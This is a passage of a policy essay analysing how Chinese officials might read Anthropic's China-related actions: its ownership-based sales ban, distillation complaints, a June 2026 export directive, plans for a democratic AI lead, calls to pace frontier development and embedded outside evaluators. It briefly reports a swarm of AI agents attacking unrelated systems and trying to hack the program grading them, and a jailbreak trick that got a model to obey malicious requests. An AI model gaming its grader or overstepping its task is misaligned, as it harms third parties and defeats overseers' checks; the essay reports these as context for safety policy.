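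The Commerce Ministry's comparison with American use of Chinese models has a similar weakness. The ministry itself says that China makes these models available to companies everywhere, including American ones. An American company that distils a model with its owner's permission is not doing what Anthropic accuses MiniMax of doing.

### Why an accusation differs from a request

Officials can use an accusation against a Chinese company as grounds to punish it, whereas a request for chip controls need not accuse any company of wrongdoing. The essay in Just Security proposes that the Commerce Department begin by blacklisting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies named in Anthropic's post. The law requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that a company acts against American interests, and the essay suggests that the documented record appears to meet that standard. Later steps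 would include sanctions on individual researchers and engineers. Anthropic wrote that it had traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, so its security records could be used as evidence against them.

An accusation may still reveal less about the accuser's aims than a request for chip controls does, because victims of fraud tend to complain whatever else they want. An official in Beijing who knows that the distillation happened might think a public complaint 80 per cent likely if the American effort is restrained and 90 per cent likely if it seeks dominance. The likelihood ratio is 0.89, so a 50 per cent belief in restraint would fall to 47 per cent. An official who believes the charge is false might put the same chances at 5 and 30 per cent, and the same starting belief would fall to 14 per cent. These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier example, but they show how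 much an official's conclusion can depend on whether they believe the accusation. Evidence that outsiders could check would therefore protect the accuser's reputation in Beijing as well as help its case in Washington.

Beijing probably learns more from what Anthropic added to its complaint than from the complaint itself. Anthropic could have closed the accounts, warned other companies and described the methods without bringing up export controls or laboratories "subject to the control of the Chinese Communist Party". In testimony to the Senate, Toner (2026) favoured measures against distillation, such as sharing intelligence and helping companies to monitor misuse, that also help with other threats. Toner also warned that worries about intellectual property must not become an excuse for withholding information that could help governments.

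One of the agencies' recommendations could make American safety claims harder to check from China. They advised companies to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them, but to inform legitimate safety researchers of any such change. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese researcher who wants to test the model may have to use the same resellers as the distillers. Anthropic would have difficulty telling the researcher from the distillers, so the researcher might receive the weakened answers too, and could not know whether a difference from the published safety tests came from the model or the countermeasure.

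## Closing services to Chinese-owned companies

Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to sell Claude to companies under Chinese control, wherever they operate. Turning customers away loses revenue, unlike asking the US government for a policy or complaining about a competitor. The theory of costly signals implies that a Chinese official should learn more from the refusal than from another letter about chips, although what they learn may not be reassuring.

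### The majority-ownership test

Anthropic already kept its services out of China, but a Chinese company could still buy them through a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore extended the ban to organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction, "regardless of where they operate". This includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in such places. CGTN (2025), China's state-run international broadcaster, noted that Russia, North Korea and Iran are also unsupported.

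If a company in Hangzhou owns 60 per cent of a software firm in a country where Anthropic sells Claude, the firm could buy Claude under the old rule but can't under the new one. If the company owned only 40 per cent, the firm would pass the majority-ownership test, but Anthropic might still refuse it because the rule also covers other forms of control. A company founded in China that has moved its headquarters abroad might pass too. The announcement doesn't explain how to count stakes held through a chain of companies. If a parent owns 60 per cent of one firm, and that firm owns 60 per cent of another, the parent has only a 36 per cent interest in the second firm but controls both.

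The rule could apply to ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba (OODA Loop, *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*, summarising the *Financial Times*). It also applies to customers who use Claude through another company's cloud (Outlook Business, *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*). Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*).

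Anthropic gave mainly security reasons. Like OpenAI in its case against DeepSeek, it stressed what Chinese law can compel companies to do, and it added that a subsidiary could use Claude to build things that end up with the military. It also mentioned distillation and the risk that these companies would "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from America and allied countries. In the same announcement, Anthropic repeated its support for strong export controls and said that AI should serve "US and allied strategic interests".

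A customer's conduct does not affect the result of the test. A Chinese-owned firm in Germany that makes accounting software is barred just like one that supplies the Chinese army, and better safety practices would not change that. A ban on customers who had broken specific rules would be easier for a Chinese reader to see as a safety measure.

### What OpenAI and Google do

More than a year earlier, in June 2024, OpenAI warned developers in China that it would block their access to its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends queries to a model. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), OpenAI described this as enforcement of its existing list of supported countries. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* reported that the block took effect in July, that OpenAI gave no specific reason, and that China had long blocked the ChatGPT app. Most ordinary users in China were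 therefore already shut out before OpenAI's block.

OpenAI's rules still depend mainly on location. Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, a customer can lose access by connecting from an unsupported country or paying with a method from one. The page has no ownership test. OpenAI's list of places where developers can use its API omits mainland China and Hong Kong but includes Singapore. Google's list for the Gemini API also omits mainland China and Hong Kong, although Google suggests that people in unlisted places try its Vertex AI cloud service. In March 2026 Google announced that everyone in Hong Kong could use the Gemini web app, as Caixin Global's *Google to Open Gemini to All Users in Hong Kong* (2026) reported.

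In July 2026 the *Financial Times* showed how much the ownership test matters. OpenAI and Google confirmed to the newspaper that they supplied advanced AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. The sales were legal, although all three parent companies were on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged ties to the Chinese military. OpenAI said it does not allow direct access from China but lets "certain companies" with Chinese owners use its tools elsewhere, Il Sole 24 Ore reported.

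| Company | Developers in mainland China | Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Not served | Not served if majority Chinese-owned |
| OpenAI | Not served | Some served |
| Google | Not on the Gemini API list | Some served |

Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's rule the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, but this overlooks OpenAI's block. Three months later, Chhabra made the narrower claim to the Senate that Anthropic was the only frontier company to refuse majority-Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world, and offered this as evidence that AI companies should put American national security first. OpenAI shares much of Anthropic's language about China but sells to some of the companies Anthropic refuses.

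### What the rule cost

When Anthropic announced the rule, one of its executives told the *Financial Times* that the effect on revenue would be in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Semafor. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had given up "several hundred million dollars" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The two figures are roughly compatible, but both come from the company, and Amodei did not say what period the loss covered or how Anthropic had estimated it. To check them, an outsider would need to know what the excluded customers had been paying and how much more they would have bought.

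The loss was probably noticeable but not painful. The investment firm InterCapital puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $9 billion at the end of 2025. If the rule cost $300 million a year, that was about 3 per cent of the later figure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, which is more than $300 million every two days.

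The excluded customers would presumably have spent more over time too. If they would still have provided 3 per cent of revenue, the rule was costing Anthropic around $500 million a quarter in revenue by the autumn of 2026. The lost profit would be smaller, because Anthropic could sell the computing power it saved to someone else, and some of the excluded customers have probably kept paying it indirectly through resellers.

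### The same cost in Washington and Beijing

Amodei mentioned the lost revenue during a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He refused, and cited the lost revenue as proof that Anthropic had defended "America's lead in AI" even against its short-term interest. Anthropic was thus using the ban as a costly signal to Washington.

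The ban can signal Anthropic's commitment as convincingly in Beijing as in Washington, but with the opposite effect on trust. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials in both capitals think a company committed to keeping China behind would adopt such a ban with a probability of 60 per cent, and a company that only talks that way with a probability of 20 per cent. The ban is three times as likely from the committed company, so an official who started out 50 per cent sure that Anthropic means it should now be 75 per cent sure. That gives officials in Washington a reason to trust Anthropic more, and officials in Beijing a reason to take its harshest statements about China literally.

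This reasoning is weaker if Anthropic expected something in return, because a company that cared only about money might also give up a few hundred million dollars in China if it thought this would win larger government contracts. The sacrifice led to little goodwill. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the department had confirmed on 4 March that it was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. He said the government had never before applied that label to an American company. The dispute was about the two limits, so the designation doesn't show that officials doubted Anthropic's position on China.

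Beijing could see Anthropic's refusal to drop the limits as another costly signal, and a more welcome one, because it shows the company will sometimes defy its government. But the limits offer China little protection. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, and he objected to fully autonomous weapons largely because today's models are too unreliable and proper safeguards don't yet exist.

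The ban may even make Anthropic's promises to hold back a dangerous model slightly more believable, because it suggests that the company sometimes gives up money for a principle. However, holding back its leading models for a few months in late 2026 could have cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Its willingness to lose several hundred million is only weak evidence that it would accept a loss that large.

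### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because of the model's skill at hacking. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic has since named Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners. Its ownership rule would have barred any majority Chinese-owned company from joining.

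This was fairly convincing as a safety measure, because Anthropic gave up sales to limit misuse. People in China also benefit when Microsoft or Google repairs a product they use. But a Chinese bank that runs Chinese software gets no such help, and Mythos could help attackers as well as defenders. In the February statement, Amodei had listed "cyber operations" among the American military's uses of Claude. A Chinese official would have good reason to ask whether American agencies could use Mythos for attacks, and could not find out from the partner list. Anthropic could address part of the worry by reporting flaws in Chinese software to its makers, without giving them the model.

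### The Commerce Department's directive of June 2026

Two months later the US government imposed a much broader restriction, this time on Anthropic. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed letter", which tells a specific company that it needs a licence for certain exports (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and applied to any foreign person anywhere. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners in the United States, even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling the two models for everyone.

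The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known use of such powers in this way. Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable's use for some hacking-related tasks. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order, so outsiders could not compare Anthropic's account with it.

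The directive lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department ended it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), and Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) gives the same date. Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return worldwide on 1 July.

An official in Beijing should draw different conclusions from the directive and from Anthropic's ownership rule. Anthropic chose to exclude Chinese-owned customers and accepted the cost, whereas the government imposed the directive against the company's will. Those who lost legal access under the directive were mostly Americans and citizens of friendly countries, because Anthropic already refused to sell in China. The directive is therefore good evidence that Washington can cut foreigners off from an American model overnight, but poor evidence that Anthropic is hostile to China.

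Mayer Brown also reports that the Commerce Department authorised release to specific trusted partners. Within three months, Anthropic and the government had each decided which organisations could use versions of Mythos. A reader in Beijing who followed the news only loosely could easily mistake the two decisions for a single policy.

### Resellers, Chinese substitutes and lost contact

The bans have not kept Chinese users away from American models. OODA Loop's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers* described how people there used virtual private networks and third-party apps to reach ChatGPT in 2024, while developers relied on proxies. Anthropic's complaint about Alibaba concerned exchanges from April to June 2026, well after the ownership rule took effect. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that when Anthropic filed to go public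 in October 2026, it acknowledged to prospective investors that third parties had circumvented its controls and that it had voluntarily reported cases of noncompliance.

The bans also helped Chinese developers find customers. When OpenAI announced its block in 2024, Alibaba and Zhipu immediately invited developers to switch to their products, according to BNN Bloomberg. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) links the growth of home-grown models to the absence of American ones. China's own block on ChatGPT and its wish for self-reliance would have encouraged that growth anyway, so it is hard to estimate how much the bans contributed. The June directive gave customers in other countries a similar reason to seek alternatives. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune that they might drift towards home-grown models, though Europe, unlike China, has few of its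 own.

Losing ordinary commercial contact probably matters more for reassurance. A business customer can run its own tests on a model, compare the results with the system card, and ask the developer's staff to explain any differences. Alibaba's engineers in Singapore may be able to do this with an OpenAI model, depending on their contract. They cannot do it openly with Claude, so Anthropic's ownership rule makes its safety claims harder to check for some of the people in China best qualified to check them.

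Further restrictions could reduce this contact at other companies too. Anthropic told investors that the US government was paying more attention to AI companies' contacts with Chinese state actors and that new rules could limit service to customers linked to China. It also warned that Beijing might respond by restricting access to American models.

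## Calls for a democratic lead and for cooperation with China

Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies, but it also wants the US government to cooperate with China on AI safety. The company has argued since early 2025 that democracies must stay ahead in AI, and since the summer of 2026 that developers should move more slowly. Amodei thinks these positions are consistent, because a lead gives America time to be careful. A Chinese official might instead read them as a request that China agree to stay behind.

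### Plans for a coalition of democracies

Sam Altman made an early case for a democratic lead in a July 2024 *Washington Post* article on who will control the future of AI. He saw only two possibilities, a democratic vision of the technology and an authoritarian one. He called for an American-led coalition of like-minded countries, with better security at AI companies, more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international norms.

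Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October, went further. It proposed an "entente" in which democracies would secure the supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. The democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of its benefits to countries that supported them. In time, even strong adversaries would do better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the period when democracies had the upper hand. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the Chinese Communist Party has spent decades studying how to avoid the same fate, so a Chinese official could easily take the phrase as a wish for their own government to fall.

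Anthropic made a democratic lead in AI a company position in its February 2025 statement on the Paris AI Action Summit. It called the summit a missed opportunity and raised the need for democracies to lead before it raised AI's security risks. It referred to "authoritarian countries" without naming China. In the same short statement, Anthropic asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to support testing by outsiders, so readers saw the competitive and reassuring messages together. The US government was already pursuing similar aims. The Cairo Review describes how US policy came to combine support for American companies seeking human-level AI with efforts to slow China down.

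Amodei set out the most detailed plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He proposed a coalition whose members would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences, and reject the use of AI for repression. Democracies would join first, then other countries willing to meet the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world. If some governments never joined, the coalition would be well placed "to contain and outcompete" them.

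Amodei calls for a democratic lead because he expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. If Chinese leaders believe this comparison, they have a strong reason to keep up.

### Anthropic's 2028 paper

On 14 May 2026, while President Trump was visiting Beijing, Anthropic published *2028*, a paper on competition with China. The paper describes two versions of the world two years later.

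In the 2028 scenario Anthropic prefers, Washington has tightened its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, with the gap still growing. Chinese AI companies sell little outside a small group of autocracies. The United States has gained enough leverage to encourage Beijing to cooperate on AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

In the other version, the US government has failed to act and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China uses them more widely in its economy and armed forces, which makes up for the gap. Cheap Chinese models, run in Huawei and Alibaba data centres, spread through poorer countries.

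Anthropic estimated in May that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, and expected America's advantage in computing power to widen the gap. It cited a forecast that Huawei's chips would supply 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Another study suggested that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic also thought the advantage would compound, because researchers with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods.

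The paper made three requests to policymakers:

- Close the routes by which China gets computing power, including smuggling, data centres abroad and gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment.
- Restrict Chinese access to American models and deter distillation, for instance by making clear in law that unauthorised distillation is illegal.
- Promote American AI abroad, so that Chinese suppliers do not gain a foothold.

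All three requests would hold back Chinese AI, and none would restrain American AI. The paper therefore makes a weak case for cooperation, although it also supports dialogue with Chinese experts on safety. Anthropic gave safety as one reason for its requests. It said only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cited a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But Anthropic acknowledged that a growing number of researchers in China's AI laboratories and policy community worry about safety.

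### Calls to slow down

In June 2026, the same month that Amodei proposed denying chips to adversaries, Anthropic also called for joint restraint. Its report *When AI Builds Itself* examined how much AI was speeding up AI research. According to a summary from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic proposed that leading laboratories coordinate to slow or pause the training of frontier models, under strict conditions, to give more time for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter on pacing AI development, and Amodei soon advocated pacing too.

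Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. There had also been a serious incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He did not want to stop training models, but to slow progress enough for safety work to keep up. His plan has three steps:

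1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did.
2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some agreements would need government support because they raise legal difficulties.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

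Later in the essay, Amodei wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require Chinese cooperation, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026). But *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile commentary, quotes his requests for a crackdown on unauthorised distillation and for stronger security at AI companies. China's Foreign Ministry criticised the essay two days after it appeared.

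Other AI leaders quickly endorsed the slowdown. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access too (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, also responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) includes Google DeepMind among the supporters, but notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Altman's reply did not mention China, and an AI leader can support pacing without wanting tighter chip controls. President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

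In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation on pacing and restated the third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. Also on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

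Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's sequel also backed three bills, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts. A reader in Beijing therefore learned of a costly act of restraint and new requests for chip controls from the same essay.

### Why a lead might make cooperation easier

Calls for a democratic lead and for cooperation with China are more compatible than they first appear. Amodei wrote in September that any slowdown in democracies should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian governments. He argued that if American companies slowed down more than that, Chinese developers would pull ahead, with nobody setting their pace.

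Suppose that developers in both countries would normally progress at the same speed, that the American lead is *L* months, and that American companies cut their speed to a fraction *r* of the Chinese speed. The lead shrinks by 1 − *r* months every month, so it lasts

*L*/(1 − *r*) months.

If American companies with a six-month lead slow to half speed, the lead lasts a year. Their models make only six months' worth of progress in that year, so the companies gain six months for safety work. Whatever speed they choose, the total delay cannot exceed their initial lead, *L*.

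In September Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. The 2028 paper aimed at a lead of one to two years but put the actual lead at only several months. On this reasoning, chip controls create the time that safety work needs. This is the best argument that Anthropic's talk of safety need not conflict with its talk of a lead.

Cooperation would remove the limit on how long America could slow down, because the gap with China would not change if both countries slowed equally. Amodei therefore has a practical reason to want China's help, and his offer to coordinate may well be sincere.

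The limit may also be looser than Amodei suggests. Anthropic says Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distilling American models. If so, slower progress in America would slow them down too, and the lead would last longer.

Anthropic's other argument is that a close race damages safety. If Chinese and American models were nearly equal, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release new models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This is plausible, and companies have sometimes used that fear to argue against regulation. OpenAI, for example, cited Chinese competition when it asked for relief from state safety rules.

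Finally, a lead may give Washington leverage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that China is willing to talk about AI because the United States is ahead. There is some logic to this, since the country that is behind gains most when the leader agrees to slow down. American chip controls do not prevent every kind of cooperation. They were in force in September, when the White House took steps towards an incident hotline with China during Xi Jinping's state visit. Amodei praised those steps.

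It is harder to show that the lead made China willing to talk. ABC News reports that Xi has called for a global framework on AI governance and that the head of China's Ministry of State Security wants faster work on preventing AI risks. A government that fears accidents has a reason to talk whether it is ahead or behind. Bessent also has an interest in crediting American strength, so his explanation is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think.

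### What the argument assumes

The case for a lead rests on the assumptions that a lead in AI models turns into a lead in power, that American companies would use it to work on safety, and that China would respond by bargaining.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies technology and national power, argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gained most from past industrial revolutions by spreading technologies such as electricity widely through their economies. This gives reason to doubt that inventing a technology first matters so much. Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and education, similarly argues in *The Race to What?* that America could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China had AI working in more factories, hospitals and vehicles. Bauschard agrees that America cannot simply stop developing AI while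 China continues, but wants Amodei to say which capabilities matter, how large a lead America needs, and for how long.

Anthropic partly accepted this point. The 2028 paper treats the adoption of AI at home and its sale abroad as separate areas of competition, and warns that faster adoption could make up for weaker models, but it still ranks model intelligence first. If Ding is right, a 12-month lead in models might do less for American security than Anthropic expects but could alarm Beijing just as much.

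It is also doubtful that companies would use a lead over China to improve safety, because they also compete with one another. By Amodei's own account, American AI accelerated sharply in the summer of 2026, and several companies had safety incidents, although America was already ahead. A larger lead over DeepSeek would not stop OpenAI from trying to overtake Anthropic. In the newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei was very concerned about AI's dangers, but not enough to delay selling shares in his company. However, the training delay that Anthropic announced in November is some evidence that a leading developer will sometimes give up part of its lead. It is better evidence than OpenAI's earlier delay, which followed a security failure.

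Amodei's September essay also claimed that Chinese developers would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Shultz objects that Amodei offered no evidence that Chinese developers are unconcerned, and that OpenAI had just admitted to six more examples of worrying behaviour by its models. His claim is also hard to reconcile with the start of the essay, where he cites a failure at an American company as a reason for the whole industry to slow down. A Chinese reader might find the account of the failure honest but the comparison with China self-serving.

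The third assumption concerns China's response. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent.

An attack is an extreme possibility, and nobody knows how likely it is. Milder reactions are easier to imagine, such as spending more on chips or relying more on distillation. The 2028 paper quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared Anthropic's Mythos Preview to "a fully automatic Gatling gun" and China's position to sharpening swords. Anthropic took the remark as a reason for urgency in Washington, but it could equally be a reason for urgency in Beijing. Anthropic also warned that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Party would have had first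 access to dangerous hacking abilities. Beijing could have the same worry about Washington and Mythos.

A growing lead could also make American promises less believable. In Anthropic's preferred future, the gap keeps widening, so the United States would need Chinese cooperation less each year. A Chinese negotiator would want to know what would hold the United States to an agreement it no longer needed. Yoder describes this problem with rising states, and it suggests that a stable lead might be a better basis for a deal than a growing one.

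Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei's thinking too. He says Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but treats it as an obedient tool of the government when discussing China. This criticism is only partly fair, since Amodei's essay mentions both possibilities for Chinese AI. It does apply to the 2028 paper's picture of American AI, which deters aggression and supports the economy without causing serious trouble at home.

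### Cooperation under chip controls

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised a practical question about the September essay. If Washington wants China to cooperate on frontier safety but also restricts its access to frontier computing power, Lee asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Lee told the Associated Press that this would be an obvious question for Beijing.

Some cooperation needs very little computing power. A hotline can help the two governments find out whether an AI-driven cyberattack was deliberate or accidental. Chinese and American experts can exchange methods for testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons. According to Shultz, Amodei told CBS News that the two countries could probably agree on a treaty against using AI to produce such weapons. China could accept all of these without agreeing to stay behind in AI, because they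 address dangers that both governments face.

An agreement to slow down would be much harder, because its terms would affect who leads. Suppose America had 11 units of computing power for training and China had 1, the ratio that Anthropic expects under tighter controls. If both halved their use, America would have 5.5 units and China 0.5, so American developers would keep their 11-to-1 advantage. If both accepted a ceiling of 2 units, China could double its use while America cut its own by more than 80 per cent. China would therefore prefer the ceiling, and America would prefer the proportional cut. Amodei's rule that a slowdown must not exceed the lead allows America to use up its advantage but not fall behind.

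Chip controls also complicate verification. To check a limit on training, inspectors would need to know roughly how many advanced chips each country has and where they are. But some Chinese developers allegedly train on smuggled chips, which they could not declare without admitting that someone had broken American law. They might also expect the US government to use the declaration to cut off their supply. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for declared chips, which would be hard to reconcile with the stricter enforcement Anthropic wants.

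### What China would get in return

The proposals ask China to accept quite a lot, and what they offer varies.

| Proposal | What China could gain | What China would have to accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | A share in AI's benefits | An end to competition with the democracies |
| Anthropic's 2028 paper, May 2026 | Safety dialogue between experts | Tighter chip controls and a lag of 12 to 24 months |
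| Amodei's essay on policy, June 2026 | Chips and other benefits, if it joined the coalition | The coalition's standards, including a ban on AI-powered repression |
| Amodei's essay on pacing, September 2026 | A slower and safer global race | Continued chip controls and some form of verification |

Of these, only the June essay openly describes how a country outside the coalition could eventually get advanced chips. China could join in theory, but the Party would have to give up uses of AI that help it control the population and adopt safeguards such as limits on surveillance and outside checks on autonomous weapons. There are good moral reasons to want these changes, but a government that turned away most of the H200s it could have bought is unlikely to change how it rules in order to buy better chips.

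The other proposals mention no Chinese concession that would lead to looser controls. The omission matters because pressure works as a bargaining tool only if the other side can end it by agreeing to something. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026), writing with Simon Goldstein, argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten to throttle China's progress, and to give up the throttling in exchange for a pacing deal that binds both sides. Their proposal is coercive, but it uses pressure to reach an agreement, while Anthropic's 2028 paper treats pressure mainly as a way to stay ahead.

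A conditional offer would probably reassure Beijing more. Anthropic could, for example, say that it would support more chip sales if Chinese developers let inspectors monitor their largest training runs. The company has a serious reason to hesitate, because the extra chips would help China catch up and Anthropic fears a close race. But without such an offer, a slowdown would mainly give China protection from accidents. How much Chinese leaders value that protection could depend heavily on whether they share Amodei's fears or think he exaggerates.

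### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders can check the arrangement with outside evaluators more easily than the rest of the pacing plan, because it does not depend on a treaty and the work has begun. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

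Embedded evaluators can check what readers of a system card have to take on trust. Amodei wants them to examine how companies train their models, check whether the companies keep their safety commitments, and report incidents. This would make pacing more believable. Observers in Beijing can't distinguish a company that has delayed training from one that has secretly started. An embedded evaluator could, and could also confirm that the company had waited the promised 14 days before using a new model in research.

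However, the evaluators see much more than anyone else does. The company can remove sensitive details from their reports, and the Chinese government gets only the published version. None of the five arrangements, one at Anthropic and four at OpenAI, involves a Chinese organisation. The evaluators' reports, like system cards, leave out how the Pentagon would use a model.

Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because those supervisors have serious government penalties behind them. METR cannot fine Anthropic, and it depends on the company's consent for access. Amodei's November proposals would partly meet this objection by writing embedded evaluators into law. Even without penalties, an evaluator can harm a company by reporting a broken promise, which gives the company some reason to keep its promises.

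For a Chinese reader, the value of a favourable report depends heavily on whether the evaluator is independent. Let *q* be the probability that it is. Suppose an independent evaluator would write a favourable report about a careful company 90 per cent of the time and about a careless one 30 per cent of the time, while an evaluator under the company's influence would always write one. The likelihood ratio of a favourable report is then

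(1 − 0.1*q*)/(1 − 0.7*q*).

The ratio is 3 if the reader is certain that the evaluator is independent, about 2.5 if the chance of independence is 90 per cent, and only about 1.5 if it is 50 per cent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a critical report now could make later favourable ones more persuasive, since an evaluator under the company's influence would not have written it. METR has already investigated the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, and Amodei links to its published findings when describing how badly the agents behaved. Companies that want foreign governments to believe favourable reports about them should therefore let evaluators publish critical ones as well.

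A Chinese specialist on an evaluation team, or one from a country that both governments trust, might do more to convince Beijing than another American report. But employee-like access would expose trade secrets to a potential competitor, and Amodei wants American AI companies to tighten their security. Washington might also object, since its June directive covered even Anthropic's foreign staff.

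## Security concern or commercial interest

Chip controls, a crackdown on distillation and the promotion of American AI abroad would all help Anthropic's business. OpenAI would gain customers if other countries banned Chinese AI infrastructure, and Nvidia would sell more chips if Washington dropped its controls. A foreign official who reads a company's warnings about China therefore has to decide how much the company believes them. Prominent critics in Washington and Beijing think Anthropic's warnings mainly serve its profits.

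### The commercial explanation

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to a company's benefit. On this view, Anthropic frightens politicians into passing rules that it can afford to follow but smaller competitors can't. Sacks was complaining about state AI laws, but the same reasoning could apply to rules that hold back Chinese developers.

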